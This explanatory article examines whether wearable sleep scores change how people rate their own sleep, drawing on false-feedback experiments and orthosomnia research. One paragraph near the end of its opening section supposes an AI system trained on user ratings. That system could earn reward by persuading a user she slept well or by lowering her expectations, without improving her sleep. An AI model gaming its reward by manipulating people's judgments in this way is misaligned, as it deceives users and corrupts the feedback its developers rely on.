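# When wellbeing scores change how people judge their own wellbeing, and what follows for AI trained on user satisfaction

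## Wellbeing scores and the self-reports they are checked against

A wellbeing score is a number that a device or software computes to represent how well a person slept, moved, recovered or felt. The best known come from wearables such as watches, rings and bands. Nearly half of American adults have used a device to track their sleep, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *AASM Sleep Prioritization Survey* of June 2025. Researchers and manufacturers often test such a score by comparing it with a self-report, the person's own rating of how they slept or feel. This comparison assumes that seeing the score doesn't change the self-report, which may be false for someone who reads the score before getting out of bed. A similar problem arises when developers tune an AI system on its users' ratings, because the system can affect the people who give them.

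### From sensor to screen

A sleep-tracking watch relies mainly on an accelerometer, which records movement, and a photoplethysmograph, which tracks the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back. The laboratory method, polysomnography, records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A technician then classifies each 30-second window of the night as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. Because the watch's sensors don't measure brain activity, it can only estimate these stages from movement and pulse.

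*Performance analysis of updated Sleep Tracking algorithms* (Charton, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google makes that estimate for Fitbit and Pixel watches. The watch extracts the intervals between heartbeats and a compressed record of movement, and sends both to Google's servers. There, one model finds the period when the wearer was trying to sleep. A second model, trained on nights that technicians had scored by hand, labels each 30-second window in that period as awake or in light, deep or REM sleep. Steps and heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies) come from the same hardware. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 such minute-by-minute quantities that Google derives from five sensors.

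The maker of a score then has to decide how much each quantity counts. In Apple's sleep score, duration counts for up to 50 points, a consistent bedtime for 30 and a lack of interruptions for 20. A reviewer at AppleInsider got 40, 30 and 14 for one night, a total of 84 out of 100. The weights reflect a judgment about what good sleep consists of. A nurse on rotating shifts could lose most of the 30 bedtime points even if she woke up rested. Apple publishes its weights, but most makers of "readiness" and "recovery" scores do not, according to *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*, a 2026 review.

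Users see the total score with a word or a piece of advice. WHOOP, which makes a wristband for athletes, turns its morning recovery score into a recommendation for how hard to train that day. Apple labels its sleep score, and in November 2025 it moved the boundaries between labels to better match how people might feel after a restless night, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges* (2025). The update changed the label for a score of 58 from "OK" to "Low".

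### How accurate the devices are

*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) tested the devices on 62 adults, some with suspected sleep apnea, during a night in a hospital sleep laboratory in Belgium. Each person wore two to four of the devices along with the laboratory's full set of electrodes. Every device correctly labelled more than 90% of the time windows in which the wearer was asleep, but only 29% to 52% of those in which the wearer was awake. A person lying awake but still in the dark produces much the same wrist signal as a sleeper. The Garmin Vivosmart 4 recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after sleep began, compared with 42 in the laboratory recording. All six devices overestimated average total sleep time, by 6 to 40 minutes, though the differences for the two Fitbit models were small enough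 to be chance.

For the finer job of telling sleep stages apart, researchers use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of windows on which the device and the technician agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because light sleep fills so much of the night that a device could label every window "light" and still be right much of the time. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Schyvens and colleagues found values from 0.21 to 0.53.

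Newer software does better, at least in its makers' tests. Charton and colleagues report 0.63 for Google's 2026 algorithm, up from 0.47 for the original one, and Apple (2025) also reports 0.63. Agreement between human technicians who score the same recording is only about 0.7 to 0.8, so there may be little room for improvement. The Apple Watch reached 0.53 in the Belgian laboratory. This lower figure may be due more to who was tested than to who ran the test, since Apple's own figure for patients in sleep clinics was 0.55.

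Trackers that are accurate on average can also be wrong on particular nights. *Beyond the Hype?*, which compared eight trackers on 18 people at home, included nights that the researchers disrupted, shortened or extended, and the errors grew sharply on those nights. The devices are therefore least reliable on broken nights, which sleepers are most likely to complain about. In *Are different consumer sleep technologies measuring the same essential aspects of sleep?*, Ravindran, Della Monica and colleagues (2026) studied 74 older adults and found that for most measures, a single night's readings correlated only weakly between devices and with the laboratory recording, though sleep duration and timing correlated more strongly.

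All of these tests concern minutes and stages of sleep. They do not validate the total score out of 100, because electrodes do not record how good a night's sleep was overall. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology*, the protocol for a trial in Mexico City, acknowledges this limitation. The trial's main outcome is Samsung's sleep score, which nobody has validated as a whole against polysomnography, so the researchers plan to check it against a questionnaire in which participants rate their own sleep.

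### Proxy, target and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something harder to measure, called the target. For example, a sleep score is a proxy for feeling rested.

Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen when people optimize a proxy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Strathern's better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, meaning the number people aim at. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the relationship as G = M + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Sometimes the expected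 value of G is higher among cases with higher M, and optimizing the proxy does no harm. In the "strong" case, the expected value of G falls toward its minimum as M rises.

In the usual examples, the goal stays the same and the proxy becomes a worse measure of it. If the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, leak into a model's training data, the model's score rises without any gain in ability. Anyone can expose the gap by writing new questions. Restedness has no such independent test. The closest substitute is to ask people how rested they feel, but they have already seen their scores. So if scores and self-reports come to agree more closely, the score may have become a better estimate of how people feel, or people may have come to feel, or at least to answer, what the score suggests.

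The problem currently affects the largest sleep trackers. In April 2026, a moderator on Fitbit's forum announced a new version of the Fitbit sleep score (StefanieFitbit, 2026, *Sleep Score*). In the post, Logan Schneider, Google's clinical lead for sleep health, said that thousands of users had filled in surveys after waking, and that the company had used machine learning to find how the device's measurements related to their answers. His reasoning was that "you know good sleep when you've had it". That is a sensible reason to use self-reports, but it also makes them the standard the score has to match.

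Those users may already have seen a score when they answered. The surveys probably came from a study that Narayanswamy and colleagues describe, which Google designed partly to improve the Fitbit score. It recruited more than 10,000 current Fitbit users for 14 nights and gave them a five-item survey each morning. Narayanswamy and colleagues mention no step to hide the scores, and according to 9to5Google's *Google launches Sleep Quality Study to improve Fitbit*, the first questionnaire of the day came an hour after waking, which left time to check the score. Researchers can avoid this by withholding scores, as in *Resilience to ghosting?*, a trial on dating and sleep in which participants wore Oura rings but had no access to the nightly summaries.

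Close agreement between scores and ratings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though none of this shows that seeing the scores influenced Google's survey answers. If every user moved their rating halfway toward the score they had just seen, the average gap between the two would halve, even with the same sensors and the same sleep. Google says on its help page that the new score "aligns more closely with how people actually feel about their sleep quality", but a study with visible scores could not show whether the score had moved closer to people's feelings or their ratings had moved closer to the score.

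### A rating that falls from 7 to 5

A woman who has never tracked her sleep might say 7 out of 10 when asked how she has been sleeping. She then buys a watch, and most mornings it shows her a number near 58 with the word "Low" beside it. A month later she answers the same question with a 5.

She may be sleeping worse. The cause could be unrelated to the watch, such as a new job or a hot month, or it could be the watch itself, if she now lies awake worrying about her score. Either way, her rating changed because her sleep did.

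Another possibility is that her sleep hasn't changed but she believes it has. She used to judge a night by how she felt at breakfast, and now she judges it partly by the score of 58. Her new belief may be more accurate, because people often fail to notice brief awakenings, as Apple observes, and the watch may have detected hers. Given the error rates above, though, the score may have misled her.

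Or she may have an accurate picture of the same sleep but judge it by a higher standard. She used to rate six and a half hours with two awakenings a 7, a decent night. Now that she has seen what the app calls "High", she rates the same night a 5. Neither her sleep nor her knowledge of it has got worse. The changed standard is hard to call an error, since a person can have good reasons to stop putting up with mediocre sleep.

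A little arithmetic shows why the rating cannot settle the matter. Treat the effects as if they simply add up, which is a simplification, and measure each in points on her scale:

change in rating = ΔS + ΔB − ΔC

ΔS is the change in her actual sleep, ΔB is the change in her belief beyond anything her sleep accounts for, and ΔC is the rise in her standard. From her rating, we know only that ΔS + ΔB − ΔC = −2. Worse sleep alone could produce this total, and so could a gloomier belief alone or a standard two points higher. A mixture could too. If her sleep improved by 1 point while her belief fell by 2 and her standard rose by 1, she would be sleeping better but rating her sleep 2 points lower. One equation with three unknowns has no unique solution, and asking thousands of people the same question would only give a more precise value for the total.

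The watch's own record helps somewhat. If her score stayed near 58 all month, she probably didn't start sleeping much less during that month, because trackers measure sleep duration best. But she has no scores from the time when she said 7, and watches tend to miss time spent lying awake. Telling the explanations apart takes other evidence, such as responses to made-up scores or answers to questions about the standard itself, which later sections cover.

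The distinction affects what she needs. If she is sleeping worse, she needs help with her sleep. If the watch has misled her, she needs better information or to stop wearing the watch. If she has raised her standard, there may be nothing to fix.

### Who is doing the optimizing

Goodhart's law applies only when someone or something is optimizing the score, and the most visible candidate is the user. She can raise her Apple sleep score by going to bed at the same time every night, whether or not she feels any better, and Google advises its users against "chasing a perfect 100". On the same help page, Google warns that scores may drop by several points under the new algorithm and reassures readers that their sleep has not suddenly got worse. Google presumably expected people to read a change in the score as a change in their sleep.

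The company also optimizes when it adjusts formulas, labels and messages and keeps the versions that users find convincing. If a version changes how people judge their sleep, and their self-reports then match the score better in the next survey, the company may keep that version without anyone intending to change people's judgment.

A learning algorithm can be trained on either the wellbeing score or the self-report. In the Mexico City trial, machine learning searches each participant's nights for patterns that predict a higher Samsung score, and the questionnaire is kept separate as a check. Suppose a designer dropped the score and trained the system on the questionnaire instead, rewarding it whenever the user's rating went up. A message could earn that reward by leading to better sleep, by persuading the user that she had slept well, or by teaching her to expect less, and the reward would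 be the same in each case.

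## Experiments with false sleep scores

A message telling a user that she slept well can raise her rating only if people judge their sleep partly by what they read about it. Comparing people who got high and low scores can't establish this, because low scores tend to follow bad nights, which leave people tired whether or not they see a score. Several groups of researchers have therefore used false feedback, meaning scores they made up or altered. They assign good and bad scores at random, so that the two groups slept equally well on average.

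### Why the scores have to be false

Observational studies make it easy to mistake an effect for a cause. Anu Realo, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, said of one such study that people's wellbeing depended on how well they thought they had slept, not on what a wrist sensor recorded, according to Neuroscience News. But people who are having a good day may rate the previous night's sleep more highly. *Switch on!*, a New Scientist feature (Thomson, 2026), describes evidence that mood and physical activity during the day do change how people think they slept.

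Assigning scores at random removes this ambiguity. It makes the change in actual sleep, ΔS in the equation above, equal on average in both groups, and a score shown in the morning can't affect the previous night's sleep. If the groups then rate that night differently, the cause must be their beliefs or their standards. Feelings later in the day are harder to interpret, because a person who reads a bad score might infer that she must be tired, or she might worry all morning and actually become tired.

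Medical researchers see this kind of response in drug trials. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to work, and a nocebo effect is a harm that comes from expecting something bad. In *The neural dynamics of positive and negative expectations of pain*, 50 people rated pain after seeing cues that supposedly reflected the current state of their brains. Their ratings averaged 44.9 after an encouraging cue, 51.4 in a control condition and 56.8 after a discouraging cue. Comparison with the control condition showed that expectation had moved the ratings in both directions. Most of the sleep experiments have no control condition, so they can show that good and bad news have different effects, but not whether the good news helped or the bad news hurt.

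### Good and bad news on waking

*Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005) starts from the finding that people with insomnia report sleepiness and poor concentration during the day, although most laboratory tests show little difference between them and good sleepers. Semler and Harvey suspected that some of these daytime problems begin when a person wakes and decides that she hasn't slept enough. She worries about coping, checks herself for heavy eyes or lapses of attention, and finds some. She may then cancel her plans or take a nap, which makes her day worse.

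Researchers gave 22 university students and staff with insomnia each a wrist movement sensor and a small grey box to put beside the bed. The participants believed that the sensor sent a sleep quality score to the box every morning. The box was a disguised pager that showed either 1, for poor sleep, or 4, for good sleep, in an order the researchers had fixed in advance. They didn't use 5, for excellent sleep, because people in a pilot test hadn't believed it. Each participant saw both scores at least once over three mornings, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to good and poor scores.

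On days that began with a score of 1, participants rated negative thoughts such as "I can't cope today" at about 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.3 on days that began with a 4. Their sleepiness averaged about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after a 1 and 3.6 after a 4. After a 1, they also monitored themselves more for signs of tiredness and did more to compensate for it. Yet the wrist sensors recorded almost identical sleep, averaging 7.2 hours before a 1 and 7.3 before a 4.

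Semler and Harvey also looked at nights when the score didn't match the sensor reading. On 23 nights, a participant slept more than six and a half hours but got a bad score, and on 8 nights, a participant slept less than that but got a good one. Participants reported more negative thoughts and more sleepiness after the longer nights with bad scores. The data are thin, and the analysis treated nights from the same person as if they came from different people. After a correction for four comparisons, the differences in thoughts and sleepiness were no longer significant, but those in self-monitoring and compensating behaviour still were.

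The researchers also excluded six of the 28 otherwise eligible participants for doubting the scores. This makes sense in a test of how belief affects people, but it means the results describe people who trusted the device. The effect might be smaller for a company whose customers are more sceptical.

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger experiment that was closer to how people use trackers. The researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that recorded movement and served as a diary. At each person's usual rising time, the watch delivered false feedback about sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The feedback was bad for 32 people and good for 31. Participants reported how they felt just before they saw it, at noon, at three o'clock and in the laboratory that evening.

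By evening, the bad-news group felt less alert (effect size d = 0.79) and more sleepy or fatigued (d = 0.55) than the good-news group. Effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.79 means that the average person in the bad-news group felt less alert than nearly 80% of the good-news group. By noon, mood and alertness had already risen more in the good-news group.

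The participants also took two computer tests that evening. One measured attentional bias (how strongly material about sleep drew their attention), and the other measured vigilance (how quickly they reacted to a signal). The differences between the groups were small (d = 0.20 and d = 0.12) and not significant. The bad news apparently made people feel worse without slowing their reactions. But with only 63 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the vigilance result runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so the data are also consistent with a moderate slowing.

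Both experiments relied mainly on self-reports. Someone who has just read that she slept badly may say she is tired because she thinks the researchers expect it, even if she feels no different. Psychologists call hints about the expected answer demand characteristics. The same doubt applies to the surveys that companies use to tune their scores.

### Tests of thinking and reaction time

A difficult test offers some protection against answers of this kind, though people can still give up on it. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) gave college students false sleep scores and then tested their thinking. Of the 164 participants usually reported, only 106 received a false score. The other 58 were in control groups.

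In the first experiment, 50 students rated how deeply they had slept and then heard a five-minute lesson about sleep. The experimenter told them that adults normally spend 20% to 25% of their sleep in REM, and that people below that range tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory and people above it better. The experimenter then attached sensors to each student and claimed that a new technique could calculate the previous night's REM percentage from daytime readings. A fake spreadsheet produced a figure of either 28.7% or 16.2%. To weaken the students' trust in their own impressions, the experimenter added that people's ratings of their sleep had little to do with its actual quality.

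The students then listened to a recording that gave a new digit every 1.6 seconds, and they had to add each digit to the one before it. Those given the higher REM figure did much better. How deeply they thought they had slept did not predict their results.

The experimenter who gave the test knew which figure each student had received, and could have unintentionally encouraged some students more than others. Draganich and Erdal therefore repeated the experiment with 114 new students, 56 of whom received a false figure. A second experimenter, who didn't know the hypotheses, gave the tests in a separate room. They also added three tests: naming words that begin with a given letter, matching symbols to numbers and repeating strings of digits. The table shows the average scores, with effect sizes calculated from the published averages and spreads.

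| Test | Told 28.7% REM | Told 16.2% REM | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, first experiment | 34.8 | 22.1 | about 2.1 |
| Adding digits, second experiment | 32.2 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| Naming words | 51.0 | 43.9 | 0.6 |
| Matching symbols (not significant) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 0.4 |
| Repeating digits (not significant) | 7.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

The gap in the adding test halved when the tester did not know the hypotheses. The experimenter may have caused some of the original difference, although chance could also explain a drop of this size between small studies. The remaining effect is large. Draganich and Erdal had expected an effect on matching symbols, but not on repeating digits, because actual sleep loss rarely impairs it.

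In *"Placebo sleep" can boost your mental performance*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2014) pointed out that the first experiment had no comparison group without feedback. Students told they had slept well scored slightly below the adult average of 36 on the adding test, so the result looks more like harm from bad feedback than help from good feedback. In the second experiment, students told they had slept well named more words than the average adult, but college students might do that anyway. Jarrett regretted that Draganich and Erdal hadn't published the control groups' scores, which would have helped settle the question.

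An article in The Conversation objected that nobody had recorded how long the students slept, so the groups might have differed from the start. Random assignment makes a large difference unlikely, and the students' own ratings of the night barely correlated with the figure they later received. The article also called the differences in performance small, but a gap of 6 to 13 correct answers on a test with a maximum of 50 does not seem small.

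The lesson at the start is a bigger problem for applying the result to trackers, because a sleep app rarely predicts how its user will do on a test soon afterwards. Students with a low figure had just learned that people like them do badly on tests, and Draganich and Erdal acknowledge that some may have become anxious or stopped trying. They argue that the students were not just doing what they thought the researchers expected. They point to the control groups, who knew the researchers were interested in sleep or had at least answered a question about it. Those students' ratings of their own sleep did not significantly predict their test scores. But they had no false figure to match, so their results show little about how students behave when they do have one.

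Rahman, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance*, changed people's beliefs about their sleep without giving them a score. Sixteen healthy young adults had eight hours to sleep one night and five the next. The researchers altered the speed of the clock so that some participants believed an eight-hour night had lasted five hours, or the reverse. People reacted faster after a five-hour night if they thought it had lasted eight hours, and more slowly after an eight-hour night if they thought it had lasted five.

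Rahman and colleagues also recorded participants' brain waves while they were awake. Slow "delta" waves, which the researchers used as a sign of the need for sleep, increased after a short night, but less so if people believed the night had been long. Believing that a long night had been short did not increase them. If these results hold up, a false belief can mask some of the effects of lost sleep in the brain, but can't produce them in someone who has slept enough. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and call for further studies with outcomes chosen in advance. With 16 people and several measures, some differences could easily arise by chance.

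These reaction times appear to conflict with the null result for vigilance in Gavriloff and colleagues' experiment. The participants and the false information were different, though, and believing that you lost three hours of sleep may matter more than seeing a poor efficiency figure. Timing may also matter, since Draganich and Erdal tested students soon after the bad news, while Gavriloff and colleagues waited until evening, when participants had had all day to notice that they were coping.

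### A score of 22 out of 100

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested for a different kind of harm, to sleep itself. A bad score might make people anxious at bedtime and keep them awake the next night. The participants described themselves as healthy sleepers and were told that they were helping to develop an automatic scoring method.

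The participants kept a sleep diary for a week and then received an email with a score supposedly based on it. Some got "Congratulations!", a smiling face and a score of 92 out of 100 in green. Others got "Sorry!", an unhappy face and a score of 22 in red. They all kept the diary for another week. They also filled in a questionnaire about their state of mind and body at bedtime three times: at the start, on the night of the email and a week later.

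Among the 46 people with complete data, the score had no detectable effect. Average mental arousal at bedtime, such as worry or racing thoughts, rose from 18.8 at the start to 19.3 on the night of the email in the low-score group, and fell from 18.4 to 17.6 in the high-score group. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Both groups recorded slightly more sleep in the second week, an extra 8 minutes a night after the low score and 13 after the high one. Anxiety came closest to showing an effect, but in the unexpected direction, falling slightly after the low score and rising slightly after the high one.

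Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may have a "buffer" against bad news about their sleep, but their own data make this explanation less convincing. Their participants averaged 9.28 on the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, a questionnaire on which higher totals mean worse sleep and a total above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. Semler and Harvey used that cut-off to confirm their diagnoses, and their participants with insomnia averaged 9.6, so the two groups slept about equally badly by this measure. The groups may have differed more in how much they worried about their sleep, since Semler and Harvey selected people who were concerned about it and Robson and colleagues selected people who reported no sleep problem.

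The score may not have been convincing. It came from the participants' own diaries, in which they had recorded an average of more than seven and a half hours of sleep a night. Someone who has just written that down has good reason to doubt a score of 22, since there was no sensor that could have detected something she missed. Robson and colleagues recommend using a movement sensor next time for this reason. They also showed the score only once and couldn't tell how long anyone had looked at it.

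The sample was also small. A simple comparison between groups of 25 and 21 people is likely to detect a difference only if it is about d = 0.8 or larger, although repeated measurements help somewhat. The experiment is fair evidence that one implausible email doesn't ruin a week of sleep, but it can't rule out a modest effect. It also has little bearing on the earlier findings about tiredness, because Robson and colleagues didn't ask people how they felt in the daytime after they saw the score.

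A more recent trial could have filled several of these gaps. NextSense, which makes earbuds that record brain activity, enrolled 40 people with mild or moderate sleep problems who had never used a tracker. After two weeks without feedback, they were to receive daily information about their sleep for two more weeks. According to the trial's entry on a clinical trials website (Syfrah, 2024), one group would see its true hours of sleep, a second would see them inflated by 10%, a third would see them reduced by 10%, and a fourth would see the true figure along with educational material. A person who slept seven hours would have read 7 hours 42 minutes in the second group and 6 hours 18 minutes in the third. Errors of this size are believable and not far from those that real trackers make. The group with accurate figures would also have helped show whether good or bad news caused any effect.

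The trial, registered as NCT06602960, began in October 2024 and ended early. NextSense said it couldn't verify whether participants had opened the messages containing the feedback. Semler and Harvey had avoided this problem by having people copy the score into a diary each morning. NextSense completed a preliminary analysis of the 40 participants, but the trial record gives no results.

### Which answers change, and for whom

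About 250 people took part in the completed experiments, not counting Draganich and Erdal's control groups. False scores changed people's daytime self-reports more consistently than their performance. In both experiments that gave people with insomnia a false score and then asked about their day, people reported more sleepiness after a bad score. The effect on performance ranged from very large to almost zero, and the largest effect came from the experiment whose tester knew what each student had been told. Only Gavriloff and colleagues compared the effects on feelings and vigilance in the same group of people with insomnia, and the confidence intervals for the two effects overlap.

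This pattern would fit a score that mainly changes how people interpret ambiguous feelings. Most people can notice some heaviness in their eyes at three in the afternoon if they look for it, and a bad score gives them a reason to look. A reaction-time test leaves less room for interpretation. New Scientist's feature nonetheless repeats the stronger claim that people who believe they slept well tend to perform better, however long they slept. Draganich and Erdal's second experiment and Rahman and colleagues' small study support that claim, but the vigilance result does not.

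The experiments also don't test whether people rate a night differently after seeing a score for it, which is the most important question for tuning a sleep score. Semler and Harvey deliberately didn't ask participants to rate their sleep, because a rating that clashed with the false score might have made them suspicious. Draganich and Erdal asked for ratings before giving the feedback, and Robson and colleagues' diaries covered later nights. A score seems likely to affect the rating, since it can change how tired people feel twelve hours later. NextSense planned to collect daily ratings of sleep quality alongside the altered figures, which would have tested this directly.

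Worried sleepers are probably the most susceptible. The clearest effects on self-reports came from people with insomnia, and the null result came from people who slept about as badly but didn't consider it a problem. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in where the score supposedly came from and what the researchers asked afterwards. Gavriloff and colleagues found a large effect after a single morning's feedback, so one bad score can be enough to affect a person's day. In Semler and Harvey's experiment, the difference in negative thoughts was about as large on the third morning as on the first. If the effect neither fades nor grows with repetition, the total effect depends mostly on how many mornings a person gets a bad score, which can be hundreds a year for someone who wears a tracker every night.

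## Orthosomnia and the effects of real sleep trackers

People who buy a sleep tracker see scores that are at least partly right, decide how seriously to take them and can stop looking at any time. Giving someone a false score on one morning can't show how months of tracker use would affect them. Some of the first reports that tracker use could cause problems came from a sleep clinic. *Orthosomnia* (Baron, Abbott and colleagues, 2017) described three patients who had come to rely on sleep trackers. The researchers coined the word, meaning "correct sleep", on the model of orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Orthosomnia, which is not a recognised diagnosis, is a preoccupation with achieving perfect sleep, often as a tracker defines it.

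### Three patients

*Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems*, from Rush University, where Baron worked, calls the first patient Mr. R., a 39-year-old who had sometimes slept badly since starting a new job several years earlier. His girlfriend gave him a tracker, and he concluded from its data that he felt tired, irritable and absent-minded only after nights of less than eight hours. He decided to get at least eight hours every night, and went to bed anxious about what the tracker would show in the morning.

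Ms. B, who was 27, complained of waking unrefreshed. When a night in the laboratory showed plenty of deep sleep, she asked why her Fitbit reported poor sleep. Her question was reasonable, because the Fitbit's data matched how she felt. Baron and colleagues observe that tracker data often felt truer to patients than laboratory recordings did. But the Fitbit was poor evidence of how deeply she slept. One of the paper's authors recalled in an interview in The Hospitalist that trackers at the time relied mainly on movement, and Baron said they couldn't tell light sleep from deep.

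The third patient, a 69-year-old man, benefited from his tracker. He took its data to his doctor, who ordered a sleep study and found sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night. He also stopped taking his sleep medication. He liked to say that the device had diagnosed him, but the author told MDedge that it "just opened the conversation".

All three patients spent more and more time in bed to raise the sleep total on their trackers, although sleep therapists advise against spending extra time in bed. Suppose a man who sleeps six and a half hours a night extends his time in bed from seven and a half hours to nine without sleeping any longer. His sleep efficiency drops from 87% to 72%, and he lies awake for two and a half hours instead of one. Yet his tracker may show more sleep, because the devices in the Belgian laboratory test detected only 29% to 52% of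 waking time. At that rate, a watch would count 43 to 64 of his 90 extra waking minutes as sleep, and from what he could tell, he would have good reason to keep going to bed early.

Three cases can't show how often this happens, or that the trackers caused it. Mr. R's trouble began years before he had a tracker. All three were patients at a sleep clinic, where someone whose tracker had caused no trouble would be unlikely to go.

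### How trying to sleep might prevent it

Pham (2026), in an editorial also titled *Orthosomnia*, uses an older theory of insomnia, the attention-intention-effort model, to explain the problem. Falling asleep is largely automatic. A person who starts to monitor her sleep may start intending to fall asleep, and then put effort into it with earlier bedtimes, stricter routines and more checking. The effort makes her more mentally and physically alert, which keeps her awake. She sleeps worse, gets a lower score and has more reason to monitor her sleep the next night.

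All of this can happen without a tracker, for example to someone who checks a bedside clock at three in the morning. A tracker adds a daily score and a target. Pham suggests that the measurement itself may be less stressful than feeling obliged to act on it, and recommends that some patients stop looking at their scores for a while.

The theory is plausible, but there is little experimental evidence for the step that would implicate trackers, that a bad score causes arousal at bedtime. Robson and colleagues tested this and found no effect, though their false score was hard to believe. Trackers can also worsen sleep in a simpler way. A person who stays in bed longer to raise her total sleep time will probably spend more of the night awake, even if she is calm.

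### Counting cases

Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, made the first estimate of how common the condition is, using questionnaires from 523 adults. To count as a case, a person had to meet four criteria:

- regular use of a sleep tracker
- a score of at least 6 out of 24 on the Athens Insomnia Scale, which asks about symptoms of insomnia
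- a score of no more than 14 out of 21 on a general anxiety questionnaire, to exclude people whose severe anxiety might have little to do with sleep
- a high score on the Anxiety and Preoccupation about Sleep Questionnaire, which runs from 10 to 50

No agreed cut-off exists for the last of these, so the researchers tried several. The table shows how many people remained after each step.

| Criterion, applied in turn | People remaining | Share of sample |
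|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 523 | 100% |
| No severe anxiety | 417 | 80% |
| Uses a sleep tracker | 137 | 26% |
| Insomnia symptoms | 83 | 16% |
| Preoccupation score of 30 or more | 73 | 14% |
| Preoccupation score of 35 or more | 45 | 9% |
| Preoccupation score of 40 or more | 16 | 3% |

The highest estimate, 14%, is a poor measure of preoccupation. The median preoccupation score in the whole sample was 31, so more than half of participants would have passed the cut-off of 30, whether or not they used a tracker. In effect, the 14% is the share of people who use a tracker, have symptoms of insomnia and are not severely anxious. The 3% estimate is more selective and falls within the 3% to 5% that the researchers had expected from clinical experience, though they acknowledge that this doesn't validate their method. The sample also limits both estimates, since 81% of participants were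 women and the median age was 21.

Jahrami and colleagues report that people with orthosomnia had more severe insomnia, with a median of 8 or 9 on the Athens scale compared with 4 for everyone else. Most of this difference follows from the definition, because cases had to score at least 6 and more than half of the sample scored below that. In a fairer comparison, among the 83 people who met the other three criteria, the researchers found that the medians for cases and non-cases differed by only one point, for example 8 against 7.

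Even that point may come partly from the questionnaire. In *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*, Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues (2025) object that the preoccupation questionnaire was not designed to measure orthosomnia and draws on statements by people with insomnia. People with insomnia will tend to agree with its statements whether or not they own a sleep tracker.

In one survey, tracker users had a median score of 35 for preoccupation with sleep, and non-users had 30. Trackers may have made people more preoccupied, or preoccupied people may have been more likely to buy trackers, and a single survey can't show which.

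Guldbrandsen and colleagues developed an alternative, the Bergen Orthosomnia Scale. They rewrote questions about obsessive healthy eating to refer to sleep, asked sleep researchers which ones were relevant, and gave the 28 remaining questions to 994 people in the UK. Statistical analysis produced two groups of six questions. One group measures interference, such as friends and family getting annoyed at how much a person talks about sleep. The other measures rigidity, such as never allowing oneself to deviate from a sleep routine.

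Because the scale doesn't require symptoms of insomnia, it shows more clearly how closely orthosomnia and insomnia are related. In a new sample of 473 people, interference correlated with insomnia at 0.28, and rigidity did not correlate with it. Both correlated more strongly with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (0.51 for interference and 0.29 for rigidity). So people who follow strict rules about sleep do not, on the whole, report sleeping worse, and people whose preoccupation with sleep disrupts their lives are only somewhat more likely to report it.

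The final scale has no questions about trackers. The researchers tried two, which asked whether a sleep app would help the person sleep better, but they kept only groups of questions with at least five strong items, so these were dropped. The two questions were closer to measuring optimism about apps than obsession with a score. The researchers argue that a person can be obsessed with sleeping correctly without measuring anything, although they don't rule out adding tracking later. The scale also has no clinical cut-off yet, so it can't provide a better estimate than the current 3% to 14%.

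### What users say about their trackers

*Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of 1,002 Norwegian adults, 461 of whom had used a sleep app, usually on a smartwatch. These users rated five statements about benefits and five about harms from 1 (total disagreement) to 5 (total agreement), so a neutral total for each set would be 15. The average total was 14.6 for benefits and 10.8 for harms. Benefits scored higher only because the average user was close to neutral about them and mildly disagreed with the statements about harms.

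About 48% of the app users in Berge and colleagues' study said they had learned a substantial amount about their sleep, and 41% found the app very useful. Only 13% said it had improved their sleep, while 16% said it had made them more worried and 3% said their sleep had got worse. These percentages combine the separate counts for men and women, because the paper's overall figures, such as 15.4% for improved sleep, match the men's answers alone.

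People with insomnia reported more harm, with an average total score of 11.6 compared with 10.2 for other users (d of about 0.4), but they weren't much more likely to agree that the app had harmed them. For example, 19% agreed that it had made them more worried about their sleep, compared with 14% of other users. The gap was larger for those who disagreed, 41% compared with 63%, because many people with insomnia gave a neutral answer. When the researchers counted only agreement and adjusted for age, sex and education, insomnia didn't predict any of the ten answers.

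Age mattered more. Among users aged 18 to 35, 23% said the app had made them stressed about their sleep and 43% said it had made them prioritise sleep more. Among those over 65, the figures were 2% and 12%. Younger users seem to take their apps more seriously.

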